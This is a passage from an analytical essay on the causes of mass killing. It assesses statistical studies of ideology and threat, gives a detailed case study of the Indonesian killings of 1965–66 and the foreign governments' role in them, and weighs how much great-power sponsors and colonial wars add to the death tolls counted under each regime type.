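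Measuring ideology the year before the killing starts creates the same timing problem as measuring regime type then. For Chile, this rule means coding the ideology of the elected socialist government, many of whose supporters became victims, instead of that of the anti-communist officers who did the killing. The rule helps prevent circular coding, but it leaves out ideologues who start killing as soon as they take power.

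In a fairer test, coders would read what leaders said and wrote before a crisis, without knowing what happened next. The test would include opposition leaders who might soon take power, and crises that ended without mass killing. Saucier and Akers (2018) took a step towards this in *Democidal Thinking* by analysing the rhetoric behind 20 mass killings. They found 20 features in most of the cases, including the belief that an outgroup has a fixed, essential nature. But because they studied only mass killings, we cannot tell which features are warning signs and which are common in any war.

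The political scientist Scott Straus compared African crises that ended differently. Kim reports in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016) that Straus found severe crises were most likely to lead to genocide where leaders had defined the nation around one group, as in Rwanda and Sudan. Similar crises did not lead to genocide in Ivory Coast, Mali and Senegal, where leaders had embraced pluralism. But van der Maat disagrees with how Straus coded Ivory Coast, and thinks it also had an ideology that defined the nation around one group.

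### Statistical tests of ideology and threat

Harff compared crises, whereas Kim used data on 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 to compare individual leaders. He classed leaders as revolutionary if they took power through force or mass protest and then transformed at least three of seven aspects of society, such as property ownership or the official ideology. Such leaders held power in 13 per cent of country-years but began 18 of the 41 genocides and politicides. That is about two per 100 country-years, compared with 0.8 for other leaders who took power irregularly, such as coup leaders, and 0.3 for those who took office by the normal rules.

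About half of the revolutionary leaders had an exclusionary ideology by Harff's coding, and only this group had a statistically significant increase in the risk of mass killing. Kim points out that revolutions favour people who take risks and have seen violence work, and often leave the winner with a loyal army. These factors should apply whether or not the leader's ideology is exclusionary, so the difference suggests that ideology contributes to the risk. But a significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ, and Kim had only 18 cases across both.

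Kim also found a higher risk among revolutionary leaders who had been in power for 10 to 25 years. If killing were only a way to win power, the risk should have faded by then. However, leaders can still be insecure after many years in power, as Mao's struggle with Liu Shaoqi suggests.

Palcu-Johnston tested ideology and threats together, using data on 158 countries from 1955 to 2011. He looked at when mass killings of at least 1,000 members of a targeted group began, and controlled for income, population, military strength, ethnic diversity, press freedom and regime type. The table shows how much each condition multiplied the odds that a mass killing would begin, first with the condition measured the year before and then in the same year.

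| Condition | Odds ratio, year before | Odds ratio, same year |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Assassination or attempted assassination | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Successful coup | 1.7 (not significant) | 4.4 |
| War between states | 1.6 (not significant) | 3.6 |

When he measured conditions a year in advance, ideology was only just significant at the 5 per cent level, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for its odds ratio of about 1 to 4. The same-year figure may be higher because some new rulers begin killing at once, as the Khmer Rouge did, or because coders were more willing to call a government exclusionary once it had started killing. These data cannot separate the two explanations.

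In a model that included both regime type and press freedom, regime type had no significant effect, while each step down on a three-step scale of press freedom roughly doubled the odds of mass killing. Press freedom overlaps heavily with democracy, so the result for regime type may not count against Rummel.

In line with Leader Maynard's theory, Palcu-Johnston expected an exclusionary ideology to make threats more likely to lead to mass killing. He tested six combinations, such as ideology with civil war, and none had a significant extra effect. He concluded that these ideologies do not significantly influence how leaders interpret threats, but his data are too thin to support that, since they are compatible with ideology either tripling the effect of civil war or reducing it by about 70 per cent. He also describes a 2019 study by Hong and Kim that found nearly the opposite. An exclusionary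 ideology and a territorial threat from another state raised the risk together, but neither did so alone.

Harff's label is also a poor measure of the kind of ideology Leader Maynard describes. It records whether a government has a doctrine that justifies persecuting some group, whereas his theory depends on whether the government portrays that group as dangerous. Palcu-Johnston suggests that future researchers measure this portrayal directly.

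### Victims, scale and motive

The argument from history to AI works only if totalitarian and fanatical regimes killed because of what their rulers and followers valued. This could mean just that ideology affects whom a government kills and how many, or it could mean, more strongly, that killing as many people as these regimes did requires fanaticism.

The modest reading has fairly good support. During Argentina's Dirty War, which began in the 1970s, all the officers served the same junta against the same guerrillas. Palcu-Johnston describes research by Adam Scharpf, who found that officers who shared the junta's ideology were far more likely to commit mass murder than those who did not. The state had almost completely defeated the guerrillas by 1976, yet it increased the violence and counted social democrats and human rights groups among its enemies. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed the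 Cham, a Muslim minority who, as Harff notes, posed no obvious threat to them, so the need to stay in power does little to explain why the regime targeted this group.

Cases such as Sri Lanka's killing of JVP supporters are hard to reconcile with the stronger reading. According to Harff, the government was close to military defeat and gave its army a free hand out of desperation, and the killing stopped once the army had destroyed the movement's leadership. Althaus and colleagues could reply that they are worried about far larger atrocities, and Hitler, Stalin and Mao all fit their description of a fanatic. But three rulers are too few to show that atrocities on that scale require fanaticism.

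Leader Maynard thinks people's values change slowly while their beliefs about the world can change fast, so a rapid turn to violence usually comes from new stories about danger. In Burma, an official who ran a village closed to Muslims said he had never met a Muslim, and thanked Facebook for giving him true information. If people like him support violence mainly because they have false beliefs about a threat, they may not want anyone's death for its own sake, and better information might change their minds.

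Althaus and colleagues can reply by pointing to absolute certainty, the first of the three traits. A fanatic treats doubt as disloyalty, so the people around him learn not to correct his mistakes. When the Soviet census of January 1937 counted millions fewer people than Stalin's public claims had implied, he suppressed the results, and his police arrested the officials in charge and shot several of them.

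## Indonesia, 1965–66

In about six months from October 1965, the Indonesian army and its civilian allies killed roughly 500,000 to 1 million people. Nearly all the victims were unarmed, and most belonged to the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI) or to organisations linked to it. The army was taking over an authoritarian but not totalitarian state, and the party it destroyed was the one that looked to Mao's China for a model. The case is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that killing on this scale comes from totalitarian regimes.

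### Sukarno, the army and the communists

President Sukarno, who had led Indonesia to independence from the Dutch, replaced parliamentary democracy in the late 1950s with a system he called Guided Democracy. He held no more national elections and governed by balancing the army, the religious parties and the Communist Party (PKI) against one another. Most parties, unions and religious organisations continued to operate, and many had their own youth wings and militias. The Polity index rates the system at −5, just outside its range for autocracies.

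The army had gained a large role in government and business under martial law in 1957. Its officers had distrusted the PKI since 1948, when they put down a communist-backed revolt at Madiun in East Java. The PKI had few weapons, but by 1965 it claimed 3.5 million members in a country of roughly 105 million. Another 20 million people belonged to its unions, peasant leagues and other groups. Only the Chinese and Soviet communist parties were larger. The PKI's campaign to enforce land reform had also made enemies of landowners and Muslim clerics.

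From 1963 Sukarno waged a low-level war against the new state of Malaysia, which he regarded as a British puppet. Both the PKI and the army used the war to strengthen themselves at home. The PKI wanted a "Fifth Force" of armed workers and peasants, and China promised weapons for it that never came. The army lobbied for emergency powers and got them in 1964. According to Melvin's *Mechanics of Mass Murder* (2017), these powers let the army impose martial law inside Indonesia without first consulting Sukarno, and call up civilian militias. From March 1965 the army tested the new arrangements in exercises across Sumatra.

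In early August 1965 Sukarno fell ill, and the army and the PKI each feared that the other would strike if he died. The PKI's leader, D. N. Aidit, was in Beijing. The historian Taomo Zhou found Chinese minutes in which Aidit told Mao that he planned to set up a military committee to confuse his enemies, and then to arm workers and peasants. Zhou thinks Aidit was describing a pre-emptive strike. Another historian, Geoffrey Robinson, thinks he may only have been explaining what the party would do if Sukarno died, according to a 2018 review of Zhou's work in The New York Review of Books.

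### The murder of the generals

Early on 1 October, junior officers calling themselves the 30 September Movement seized and killed six senior generals and a lieutenant. They said they had acted to protect Sukarno from a coup that the generals were planning with the CIA. Sukarno did not back them, and Major General Suharto, who commanded the army's strategic reserve, defeated them in Jakarta within about a day.

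Suharto blamed the whole PKI for the plot, although its politburo and its millions of ordinary members had known nothing about it. John Roosa's *Pretext for Mass Murder* traced the plot to Aidit and a secret section of the party called the Special Bureau. The army took control of newspapers and radio and spread an invented story that communist women had castrated the generals and gouged out their eyes. Aidit went into hiding and told party officials to avoid anything that might provoke the army. Soldiers caught him on 22 November and shot him.

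### The army's records from Aceh

For decades, historians had almost no Indonesian documents about the killings. In 2010 Melvin asked for files at a government archive in Aceh, the province at the northern tip of Sumatra, and received 3,000 pages of classified army papers.

They show that the army began issuing orders on the first day. On the morning of 1 October, Suharto cabled Aceh's commander, Ishak Djuarsa, that there had been a coup in Jakarta. At midnight the army's commander for Sumatra ordered all members of the armed forces to "completely annihilate" the counter-revolution, down to the roots. On 4 October the council that ran Aceh, which included Djuarsa, the governor and the police chief, announced that it was "mandatory" for the people to help.

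Djuarsa then toured the province, meeting officers and officials in each district before speaking to crowds on sports fields. A schoolteacher at one rally remembered him threatening to punish villagers who found PKI members and did not kill them. Public killings began after these visits. The army listed 1,941 such deaths across Aceh, with the victims' names, ages and organisations, but recorded the killers as unknown.

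On 14 October Djuarsa set up a "War Room" to coordinate the campaign, and the army began killing its prisoners. It held them in jails, military buildings and government offices, then trucked them to beaches, plantations and mountain roads, where soldiers shot or beheaded many of them. At other sites the army had villagers or militiamen do the killing and dig the graves.

These records are strong evidence that commanders in Aceh directed the campaign, but they do not show when the army decided to kill so many people. The order of 1 October targeted the 30 September Movement rather than the PKI, and "annihilate" can mean destroying an organisation without killing everyone in it. Melvin does not think the army necessarily foresaw the scale of the killing, and she dates the decision to exterminate the prisoners to after the jails had filled. Her evidence for individual killing sites comes largely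 from interviews conducted more than 40 years later. The records come from one province, and most of the victims lived elsewhere.

Melvin uses the records to argue that the killings were legally a genocide, because the army described its victims as atheists and as a distinct national group of communists. Harff lists the killings as a politicide, which seems to fit better because most victims were killed for their real or alleged political affiliation. But the army and its allies also attacked Chinese Indonesians, and Djuarsa expelled some 10,000 of them from Aceh in 1966.

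### The campaign in the rest of the country

Foreign witnesses described similar methods on Java. In *Accomplices in atrocity*, Simpson recounts what a British engineer saw near a textile factory in Pasuruan, East Java. The local commander used lists of party and union members to sort people into five categories. His men killed everyone in the first three and arrested the rest, and the engineer estimated that 2,000 people had died in the area since late November.

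The army relied heavily on civilians. It had used local militias since the war of independence, and in 1965 it armed and directed the youth wings of anti-communist parties, above all Ansor, which belonged to the Muslim organisation Nahdlatul Ulama. Some preachers gave the killings religious approval. In December the American consulate in Medan reported that preachers from Muhammadiyah, another large Muslim organisation, were comparing shedding a communist's blood to killing a chicken. Hindus also took part in the killings on Bali, as did Christians elsewhere.

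Nobody made a reliable national count of the dead. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia* (2017) gives at least 500,000 and possibly 1 million. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the killings, in its official history, quotes the embassy as admitting in April 1966 that it did not know whether the figure was "closer to 100,000 or 1,000,000". Richard Howland, a diplomat who had served there, later estimated 105,000, partly using figures from an Indonesian lieutenant colonel. That total is almost certainly much too low, because the officer counted only 6,000 dead on Bali, where most scholars now accept about 80,000, or some 4 per cent of the island's people.

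The army also detained about a million people, most of them without charge. In *The Killing Season* (2018), which covers the whole country, Robinson found that long-term detention was most common where there was the least killing. The killing began at very different times from region to region.

| Region | When mass killing began | Local circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Aceh | Early October | Army and civilian leaders backed the campaign at once |
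| Central Java | Late October | Para-commandos arrived and armed Muslim youths |
| East Java | Early November | Ansor did much of the killing, sometimes without army approval |
| Bali | December | The governor and regional commander resisted until outside troops came |
| Flores | February 1966 | A largely Catholic island far from the capital |
| Jakarta and West Java | Relatively few killings | The army mostly imprisoned people |

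### Was the violence spontaneous?

The army's official account is that ordinary Indonesians rose up in fury against the PKI and that soldiers could not hold them back. Marshall Green, the American ambassador at the time, wrote much the same in his memoirs. Some scholars have held a more careful version of this view, pointing to land disputes and to the divide on Java between strict Muslims and those who mixed Islam with older customs. They argue that the violence varied too much from place to place to have had a single director.

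Local hatred was real, but it does not explain the timing of the mass killing. Muslims in Bone, on the island of Sulawesi, reportedly broke into a detention camp and killed 200 PKI prisoners, and Ansor members in Central Java used the campaign to settle personal feuds. The quarrels over land and religion were years old, yet had caused only scattered deaths before October 1965. Bali, where the conflict over land was among the worst, stayed fairly quiet for two months, then had some of the heaviest killing in the country after the army's position changed. On the small island of Roti, crowds played almost no part. An American anthropologist living there reported that an army detachment executed two communists early in 1966, then returned in March and executed at least 70 more.

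Robinson concludes that the killing varied mainly with how quickly the army could find local allies. According to *Victimización y negación*, a Spanish-language review of recent research, Roosa's case studies also attribute some of the variation to what soldiers and militias did in each place. This explanation could be made to fit any pattern, since a district with little killing can always be described as one where the army was weak. But Bali is a fair test, because the army's strength there changed while the local quarrels stayed much the same.

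The army did not control all of the killing. In late December East Java's police chief told the Americans that the killings were very hard to stop. But at about the same time, the embassy heard that the army was quietly handing 10 to 15 prisoners a night to Muslim groups for execution, so the army controlled at least some of the killing that looked uncontrolled.

### What foreign governments did

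The United States had been trying to weaken Sukarno and the PKI since the 1950s. It secretly armed regional rebels in 1957–58 and, after they lost, trained and equipped the army. Simpson found that in August 1964 the United States adopted a covert strategy of provoking a violent clash between the army and the PKI. Britain, which was defending Malaysia, had begun its own covert campaign in 1963. Edward Peck, a senior Foreign Office official, suggested encouraging "a premature PKI coup", as long as it failed.

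Events followed Peck's suggestion closely, but the released files do not support some writers' belief that the CIA or Britain's MI6 arranged them. The files show Western officials reacting to the murders with surprise and confusion, and Robinson, who is very critical of both governments, rejects the idea of a foreign plot. But the files also show that both governments wanted a clash, worked to bring one about, and helped the army once the clash began.

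Early American help to the army included reassurance. A note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Indonesia to the Department of State* (1965) records that by 15 October the Americans had satisfied General Nasution, the defence minister, about Britain's military intentions, presumably by telling him that Britain would not attack while the army was busy with the PKI. Para-commandos who had been assigned to the Malaysian campaign soon went to Central Java to lead the killing there. We can reasonably infer that the reassurance made this easier, but no released document proves it.

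Simpson writes that the army also requested radios, small arms and other supplies worth more than a million dollars, and that an Indonesian general discussed the requests with an American contact in Bangkok. Melvin writes in an article for Indonesia at Melbourne that the United States supplied communications equipment in October. The journalist Kadane gave more detail, based on interviews with former officials, in *Ex-agents say CIA compiled death lists for Indonesians* (1990) and in a letter seven years later. The officials told her that the US Air Force flew powerful radios to Suharto's headquarters, and that American intelligence then listened in on them and heard orders to kill particular people. The supply of radios is well documented, but the eavesdropping story relies on officials she did not name.

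The clearest document on money is Green's *Telegram From the Embassy in Indonesia to the Department of State* of 2 December (Green, 1965). It endorsed a secret payment of 50 million rupiah, worth tens of thousands of dollars, for a group called Kap-Gestapu. Green described the group as "army-inspired but civilian-staffed" and said it was carrying the burden of the repression, particularly in Central Java.

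The lists of names are the best-known part of the American role. Robert Martens, a political officer at the embassy, told Kadane that he had given an Indonesian intermediary thousands of names of PKI leaders and officials over several months. Kadane put the total at up to 5,000. Other officials said the embassy used the lists to check off who was dead or captured. The intermediary confirmed to her that he had received the lists and passed them on, and that they then went to Suharto's headquarters.

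The CIA denied any part in compiling or passing on lists for killing. ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, notes that New York Times reporter Michael Wines checked the transcripts of Kadane's interviews and disputed her account. Much of the disagreement was over who had approved the handover and how useful the names were. Edward Masters, Martens's superior, said the army could have found communist leaders without American help. Green's own reporting suggests that the lists had some value. *CIA Stalling State Department Histories* (Blanton 2001) quotes a message Green sent in August 1966, saying that Indonesian security officials were apparently using an embassy list because they lacked "even the simplest overt information" about the PKI's leadership. Most of the killing was over by then, so the message is weaker evidence about how the lists were used at the height of the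 killing.

Simpson says that Australia joined the United States and Britain in producing propaganda that demonised the PKI and tied the murders to China. Australia's part is less well documented than America's. In May 1966 Green told Washington privately that the army had manufactured the charges against China for "the propaganda needs of the moment" and that the embassy did not think China had been a primary factor. Melvin says that Green and other American officials repeated the charges anyway.

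The Soviet Union was not friendly to the PKI either. The party had sided with China in the Sino-Soviet split, and Moscow kept shipping weapons to the Indonesian army throughout the killings.

### What the embassy knew, and what is still secret

In October American diplomats were unsure whether they were seeing a massacre or the start of a communist uprising. By 8 November they were reporting "wholesale killings" in northern Sumatra, and on 13 November a police official told them that civilians were killing 50 to 100 PKI members every night in Central and East Java with the army's blessing. Later that month a missionary passed on a report of 15,000 dead at Tulungagung alone.

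They also had good reason to think that most of the victims were innocent of the plot. In 2017 the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, published 39 of the embassy's files in *Newly Declassified U.S. Embassy Jakarta Files Detail Army Killings*. One is a November cable reporting that party members in Yogyakarta had known nothing of the plot in advance and were thoroughly confused. Another, dated 30 November, reports that many provinces were solving the problem of feeding and housing PKI prisoners by executing them. Green endorsed the payment to Kap-Gestapu two days later.

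On 21 December the embassy estimated the death toll at 100,000. American officials made no public protest, and Walt Rostow, a White House adviser, later told President Johnson that "our policy was silence".

Important records are still missing. William Colby, who ran the CIA's operations in Asia, replied to Green's telegram about the money with a four-page memo. The official history left out the memo's entire text, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). When the embassy files were released in 2017, several hundred documents were still under review, and the CIA's own files remained classified. The Pentagon's and MI6's files were also still classified in 2018. China opened some of its foreign ministry records in 2008 but closed them again in 2013, and the Indonesian army has never opened its central archives. These gaps matter most for covert operations before October 1965, so the released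 files probably understate the foreign role, though we cannot tell by how much.

### How many would have died without foreign help

The army did not need foreign help to begin the killings. It issued its first orders on 1 October and was organising killings in Aceh a week later, before Washington had decided on any new covert aid. Green wrote that Kap-Gestapu would "of course continue" without American money. Even if all 5,000 people on the embassy's lists died because they were listed, they would make up at most 1 per cent of the victims.

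The effect of the radios is harder to assess. Kadane's sources said that troops on Java and the outer islands had no other way to talk directly to Jakarta, so better communications may have made the campaign faster and more thorough. But killing was already under way in several provinces, and local commanders and militias did not need constant instructions from the capital to continue it. Hundreds of thousands of people would probably still have died if the Americans had sent nothing. If foreign aid raised the toll by even 5 per cent, though, it caused 25,000 to 50,000 deaths.

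Active opposition might have saved many more. Simpson argues that Indonesia's foreign supporters could have limited the violence if they had wanted to. The army was taking over a bankrupt economy and badly wanted Western credit and food, so a threat to withhold them would have put pressure on it. In the late 1970s the Carter administration and human rights groups pressed Suharto's government, and it released most of the remaining political prisoners. That shows the regime could respond to pressure, though freeing prisoners after a decade in power was much less risky than sparing its main rival during a coup.

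Robinson goes further, arguing that without support from powerful states, and in a different international setting, the mass killing would not have happened. He counts as support the years of American aid and encouragement that had built up the army as a political force. His claim is plausible but nearly impossible to test, because an Indonesia without the Cold War would have differed in many other ways. The army had its own reasons to hate the PKI, dating from 1948, and most of its heavy weapons came from the Soviet Union.

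### What each theory would have predicted in mid-1965

An analyst who looked only at regime type would have seen some danger. Indonesia had weak limits on its ruler and counts as an autocracy under the broad threshold that Harff seems to have used. Hazlett's equation puts such a country above Harff's warning level if it is in crisis and its trade is ordinary or low, though hyperinflation and multiple exchange rates make Indonesia's trade figure uncertain. This result does not independently test the equation, because Indonesia is one of the cases used to derive it. The result also depends on a crisis, and in mid-1965 nobody could be sure that one would begin.

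Someone watching for future totalitarians would have worried about the PKI, as American officials did. It was a disciplined Marxist–Leninist party with growing power and close ties to Mao. We cannot know what it would have done in government, and it might have killed a great many people. But anyone who based a forecast on that fear would have identified the victims as the likely killers. The army's propaganda used the same fear to justify the massacres.

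Indonesia is weaker evidence against the claim that totalitarian regimes have killed the most people. Its victims amount to about 1 per cent of the deaths that Althaus and colleagues attribute to authoritarian regimes. They made up between 0.5 and 1 per cent of Indonesia's population, whereas the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's. The case shows that an ordinary military takeover can kill very large numbers of people, but not that such takeovers are as deadly as the worst totalitarian regimes.

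Valentino's work on guerrilla wars would not have helped predict the killings, since the PKI had no guerrillas. His broader argument about threats to rulers fits better. He found that sudden attacks like the murder of the generals preceded many mass killings, and the PKI was a serious political rival to the army. But the threat to the army does not easily explain the scale of its response. The movement had collapsed before the massacres began, and the PKI hardly fought back. The army may have feared that such a large party would recover if its members lived, but it faced the same party in West Java, where it mostly imprisoned members rather than killing them.

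Foreign sponsorship would have been a confusing indicator in mid-1965. The United States had terrible relations with Sukarno, the Soviet Union was arming his soldiers, and China was courting the PKI. An analyst with access to secret files would have known that the United States and Britain wanted the army to attack the PKI. But the United States also backed anti-communist armies in Thailand and the Philippines, which killed far fewer people in those years. Sponsorship also cannot explain why the killings differed so much between Bali and West Java, where the same army had the same foreign backers.

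As in Chile, Harff's measure of ideology would have missed the danger, since Sukarno's government included communists. Leader Maynard's theory fits the events much better. The army and its allies portrayed PKI members as murderers, traitors and infidels, told people it was their duty to help destroy them, and warned that the communists would otherwise kill first. The murders of the generals also put Suharto, who was ready to defy Sukarno, in charge of the army. But officers had held similar views of the PKI since 1948 without launching a massacre on this scale, so their beliefs alone would not have been enough to predict one in 1965.

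The army's leaders were probably not fanatics in Althaus and colleagues' sense. They had no plan to remake humanity, and American officials who dealt with them saw "a power struggle, not an ideological struggle". They also let most of their prisoners live and eventually released them, which suggests that they did not want communists dead for its own sake. Some of the militiamen and preachers fit the description better. If fanaticism mattered, it may have mattered more among the people who did the killing than among those who ordered it. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which followers merely conform to what their leaders believe.

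Van der Maat's theory of elite rivalry comes closest, and Indonesia is one of the twelve cases on which he bases it. By destroying the PKI, Suharto removed the mass support that Sukarno relied on to balance the army, and by March 1966 he had forced Sukarno to hand over his powers. The elite purge that the theory predicts also took place. By 18 October the army was screening all its officers and had detained 40 in a few days, according to the U.S. State Department telegram. Officials such as Bali's governor had to join the campaign or lose their positions. But the PKI was itself a powerful rival, not just a third party whose destruction would weaken someone else. And an analyst in mid-1965 who knew only that Indonesia's rulers were rivals would have expected a purge or a coup rather than a massacre.

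None of these theories explains well why the army killed its prisoners in some provinces and kept them alive in others. Robinson suggests that regional commanders had a general order to destroy the left and chose their own methods. Practical concerns may also have played a part. Joseph Lazarsky, the CIA's deputy station chief in Jakarta, recalled that Suharto and his advisers reasoned that "if you keep them alive, you have to feed them".

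## Great-power sponsors and the killing democracies do abroad

Althaus and colleagues count the Indonesian victims of 1965–66 under authoritarian regimes because an authoritarian army organised the killing. They acknowledge that the United States supported that army, but this doesn't affect their totals. Assigning each death to the regime that did the killing is a sensible way to find out which regimes kill. However, it leaves out the governments that armed, paid or protected those regimes, so it may make democracies look better than they should. Democratic governments have rarely massacred their own voters, but they have backed dictators who killed on a large scale and have themselves killed many people in colonies and foreign wars.

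### Degrees of involvement

The word "sponsor" covers very different kinds of involvement, and an outside state may also do some of the killing itself.

| Degree | What the outside state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct killing | Its own forces kill civilians | Soviet troops and aircraft destroyed villages in Afghanistan in the 1980s |
| Direction | Its officials plan or command killing by others | CIA officers helped run the Phoenix programme, in which South Vietnamese forces killed some 20,000 suspected communists |
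| Material help | It supplies arms, money, training or intelligence | The United States armed Indonesia during the occupation of East Timor |
| Diplomatic cover | It shields the killers from outside pressure | The United States and China backed Pakistan in 1971 while its army killed Bengalis |
| Failure to restrain | It has influence over the killers and does not use it | Serbia did nothing to stop the Bosnian Serb army at Srebrenica in 1995 |

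The table runs from the closest involvement to the most distant, but even a distant sponsor may be able to save many lives. On 6 December 1975 President Ford told Suharto that the United States would not press him over East Timor, and Indonesia invaded the next day. A firm refusal at that meeting might have saved more people than holding back several shipments of rifles. A state can also give a great deal of material help without being a sponsor in any useful sense. During the Second World War the United States sent the Soviet Union trucks to fight Germany, and in 1944 Stalin's police used some of them to deport the Chechens.

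The International Court of Justice drew similar distinctions in 2007, when it ruled on Serbia's part in the Srebrenica massacre of about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Serbia had paid and armed the Bosnian Serb army for years. The court held that Serbia had not committed the genocide, because it did not control the operation. It also found that Serbia was not complicit, because nobody had proved that its leaders knew of the plan when they supplied aid. But the court ruled that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers and made no attempt to use it.

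A legal test based on control will miss many sponsors, because sponsors often give up control on purpose. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl (2021) studied states that supported foreign rebels between 1975 and 2009, distinguishing those that supervised the rebels from those that took a "hands-off" approach. They found, unexpectedly, that greater capabilities made states more likely to take the hands-off approach.

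### Harff's 37 episodes by patron

Harff did not record who backed the killers on her list, so the following table assigns each episode to the power that supplied most of the arms or diplomatic support during the killing, and adds up her estimates of the victims.

| Main patron | Episodes | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, close ties | Indonesia (1965–66 and East Timor), South Vietnam, Pakistan 1971, Guatemala, El Salvador, Chile, Argentina, Philippines | 2.2–5.1 |
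| United States, looser ties | Pakistan 1973–77, Congo-Kinshasa 1977–79, Somalia | under 0.1 |
| Soviet Union | Afghanistan, Iraq (twice), Uganda under Amin, Syria, Ethiopia | 2.1–2.5 |
| China | Cambodia | 1.9–3.5 |
| None (China itself) | Tibet, Cultural Revolution | 0.5–0.9 |
| Rival or changing patrons | Sudan (twice), Angola, Congo-Kinshasa 1964–65 | 2.9–3.1 |
| Other states, or no clear patron | Rwanda (twice), Burundi (three times), Uganda 1980–86, Bosnia, Algeria, Sri Lanka, Iran, Burma, Serbia | 1.2–2.1 |

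Several of these assignments are debatable. Iraq bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, but when it attacked the Kurds in 1988 it was also getting arms from France and intelligence from the United States. Assigning that episode to a different sponsor would change the totals little. Pakistan in 1971 matters far more. It accounts for about half the deaths in the first row, and China backed the same government. Without it, the American total falls to between 1.2 and 2.1 million.

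A patron does not always support its ally's crimes at the time. Harff notes that the Carter administration knew Guatemala's government was behind the death squads and restricted military aid because of it. The worst massacres there came in the early 1980s, after those restrictions began.

Even if we blame the United States fully for all nine episodes in the first row, the ranking of regimes by deaths hardly changes. The nine episodes amount to between 1 and 2 per cent of the 253 million deaths that Althaus and colleagues divide by regime type. Moving them all to the democratic column would raise the democratic share from under 3 per cent to at most about 5 per cent, and the democratic rate from under 5 to about 7 deaths per 100,000 person-years. That is still well below the authoritarian rate of about 18 and the totalitarian rate of at least 370. This calculation overstates the change, because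 several of the nine episodes were too small to be included in the 253 million.

The effect is so small because most of the 253 million died in the world wars, under Stalin and Mao, or in the nineteenth century, and Harff's list starts in 1955. But the same nine American-backed episodes account for between 20 and 29 per cent of the deaths on her list. Soviet and Chinese clients account for more, a combined 4 to 6 million deaths, so the recount doesn't make the United States the leading sponsor. Still, someone who looked only at the killers' own regimes would wrongly conclude that liberal democracies had almost nothing to do with mass killing after 1955.

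Harff says that Cold War rivalries "trumped humanitarian concerns" in Vietnam, Cambodia, Afghanistan, Angola and Central America, but her statistical model has no measure of great-power sponsorship. It includes trade because she reasons that isolated rulers expect to get away with more. A ruler with a powerful sponsor may expect the same.

### Whether foreign support raises the death toll

Counting clients doesn't show that patrons made them more violent. To find that out, researchers compare conflicts with and without outside support.

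In *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (2018), Perkoski and Chenoweth examined 308 campaigns to overthrow a government, secede or expel an occupier. Governments killed at least 1,000 civilians in 43 per cent of them. Compared with campaigns in which neither side had foreign state support, mass killing was 5 times as likely when only the government had it, 21 times when both sides did, and nearly 25 times when only the dissidents did. These multiples must apply to odds, since no probability above 4 per cent could rise 25-fold. A 10 per cent chance without foreign support would rise to about 36, 70 and 74 per cent in those three cases.

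Foreign aid to a government's opponents was associated with more killing than aid to the government, and the figure was about the same whether or not the government also had a sponsor. This fits Valentino's argument that rulers kill when they feel threatened, because rebels with foreign backing are more dangerous. The association also held for nonviolent movements, and Perkoski and Chenoweth advise dissidents to be wary of money or equipment from foreign states.

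The figure of 25 probably overstates the effect, because foreign governments also send help in response to massacres. Perkoski and Chenoweth themselves report about 2,000 deaths in Syria between March and August 2011, while the protests were still mainly nonviolent and before most of the foreign weapons reached the opposition. Comparing whole campaigns can make such aid look like a cause of killing that had already begun.

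The sponsor's regime type may also matter. *Regime Type of Foreign Supporters of Resistance Movements* covers campaigns from 1981 to 2013 and finds that governments used less violent repression when democracies supported their opponents. The paper's explanation is that rulers fear for their reputation when democracies are involved. But democracies may also prefer to help movements that face milder governments, which would produce the same result without any deterrence. The paper measures repression in general, so its finding does not directly contradict Perkoski and Chenoweth's result for mass killing.

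Research on military aid to governments is less favourable to democratic sponsors. The Modern War Institute's *Does Security Assistance Work?* summarises a study of the aftermath of 171 internal armed conflicts that ended between 1956 and 2012, which found that military aid and arms transfers both made recipient governments more repressive. *Arming Agents or Assailants?* covers American military aid to 180 countries from 1991 to 2011. Weapons and other material aid were associated with more abuse on average, but with less repression when the recipient was a full democracy. Military education and money for specific programmes were associated with a lower chance that the government would deliberately kill civilians.

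Political Violence at a Glance's *Do No Harm* (2023) similarly reports that lethal security aid, which includes weapons and combat training, raised the risk of extrajudicial killing, while non-lethal aid such as professional education seemed to lower it. But in authoritarian states whose rulers had set up rival security forces to protect themselves from coups, every kind of security aid was associated with harm to civilians.

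It is hard to tell how much of this the aid caused. A patron may send more weapons to a government that is already fighting a dirty war, or cut one off because of its abuses. *Drug Wars Collateral Damage*, on American anti-drug aid in Latin America, criticises earlier research for being unable to rule out this kind of reverse causation. The study of 171 conflicts tried to avoid this problem for weapons transfers by using an instrument, a variable that should affect repression only through the flow of arms, so its result is somewhat stronger evidence than a plain correlation.

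Aid may also lead recipients to hide abuses. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) makes the general point that reported abuse can fall while total abuse rises, if a government starts hiding what it used to do openly. The American Leahy laws give recipients a reason to hide abuses by barring help to military units that commit gross human rights violations. If aid encourages concealment, studies based on reported abuses will underestimate the harm aid does.

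None of this research on aid to governments measures mass killing on the scale of Harff's cases, and the effect of aid depends on the recipient. The United States armed El Salvador's government in the 1980s while its forces killed tens of thousands of civilians. It kept giving the government military aid after the 1992 peace agreement, and no comparable killing followed. Arming a government at war with part of its own population probably makes killing worse, but nobody can say by how much.

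### Colonial wars

Most data on mass killing within states leave out colonies. Harff, for example, excludes the killings in Angola in 1961–62 because Angola still belonged to Portugal. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald (2023) collected 193 cases in which a European state or another great power fought a colonial war outside Europe between 1816 and 2003. He compared them with existing data on wars between states.

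| | Colonial wars | Wars between states |
|---|---|---|
| State targeted civilians | 76% | 31% |
| State killed at least 50,000 civilians within five years | 12% | 6% |
| The same, twentieth century only | 21% | 7% |

Soldiers burned villages in 72 per cent of the colonial cases and destroyed food in 45 per cent. Eight of the mass killings happened after 1945, whereas Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay had found only two in colonial wars of that period. The additional cases seem to include the Dutch campaign in Indonesia and the French campaign in Madagascar, both under elected governments.

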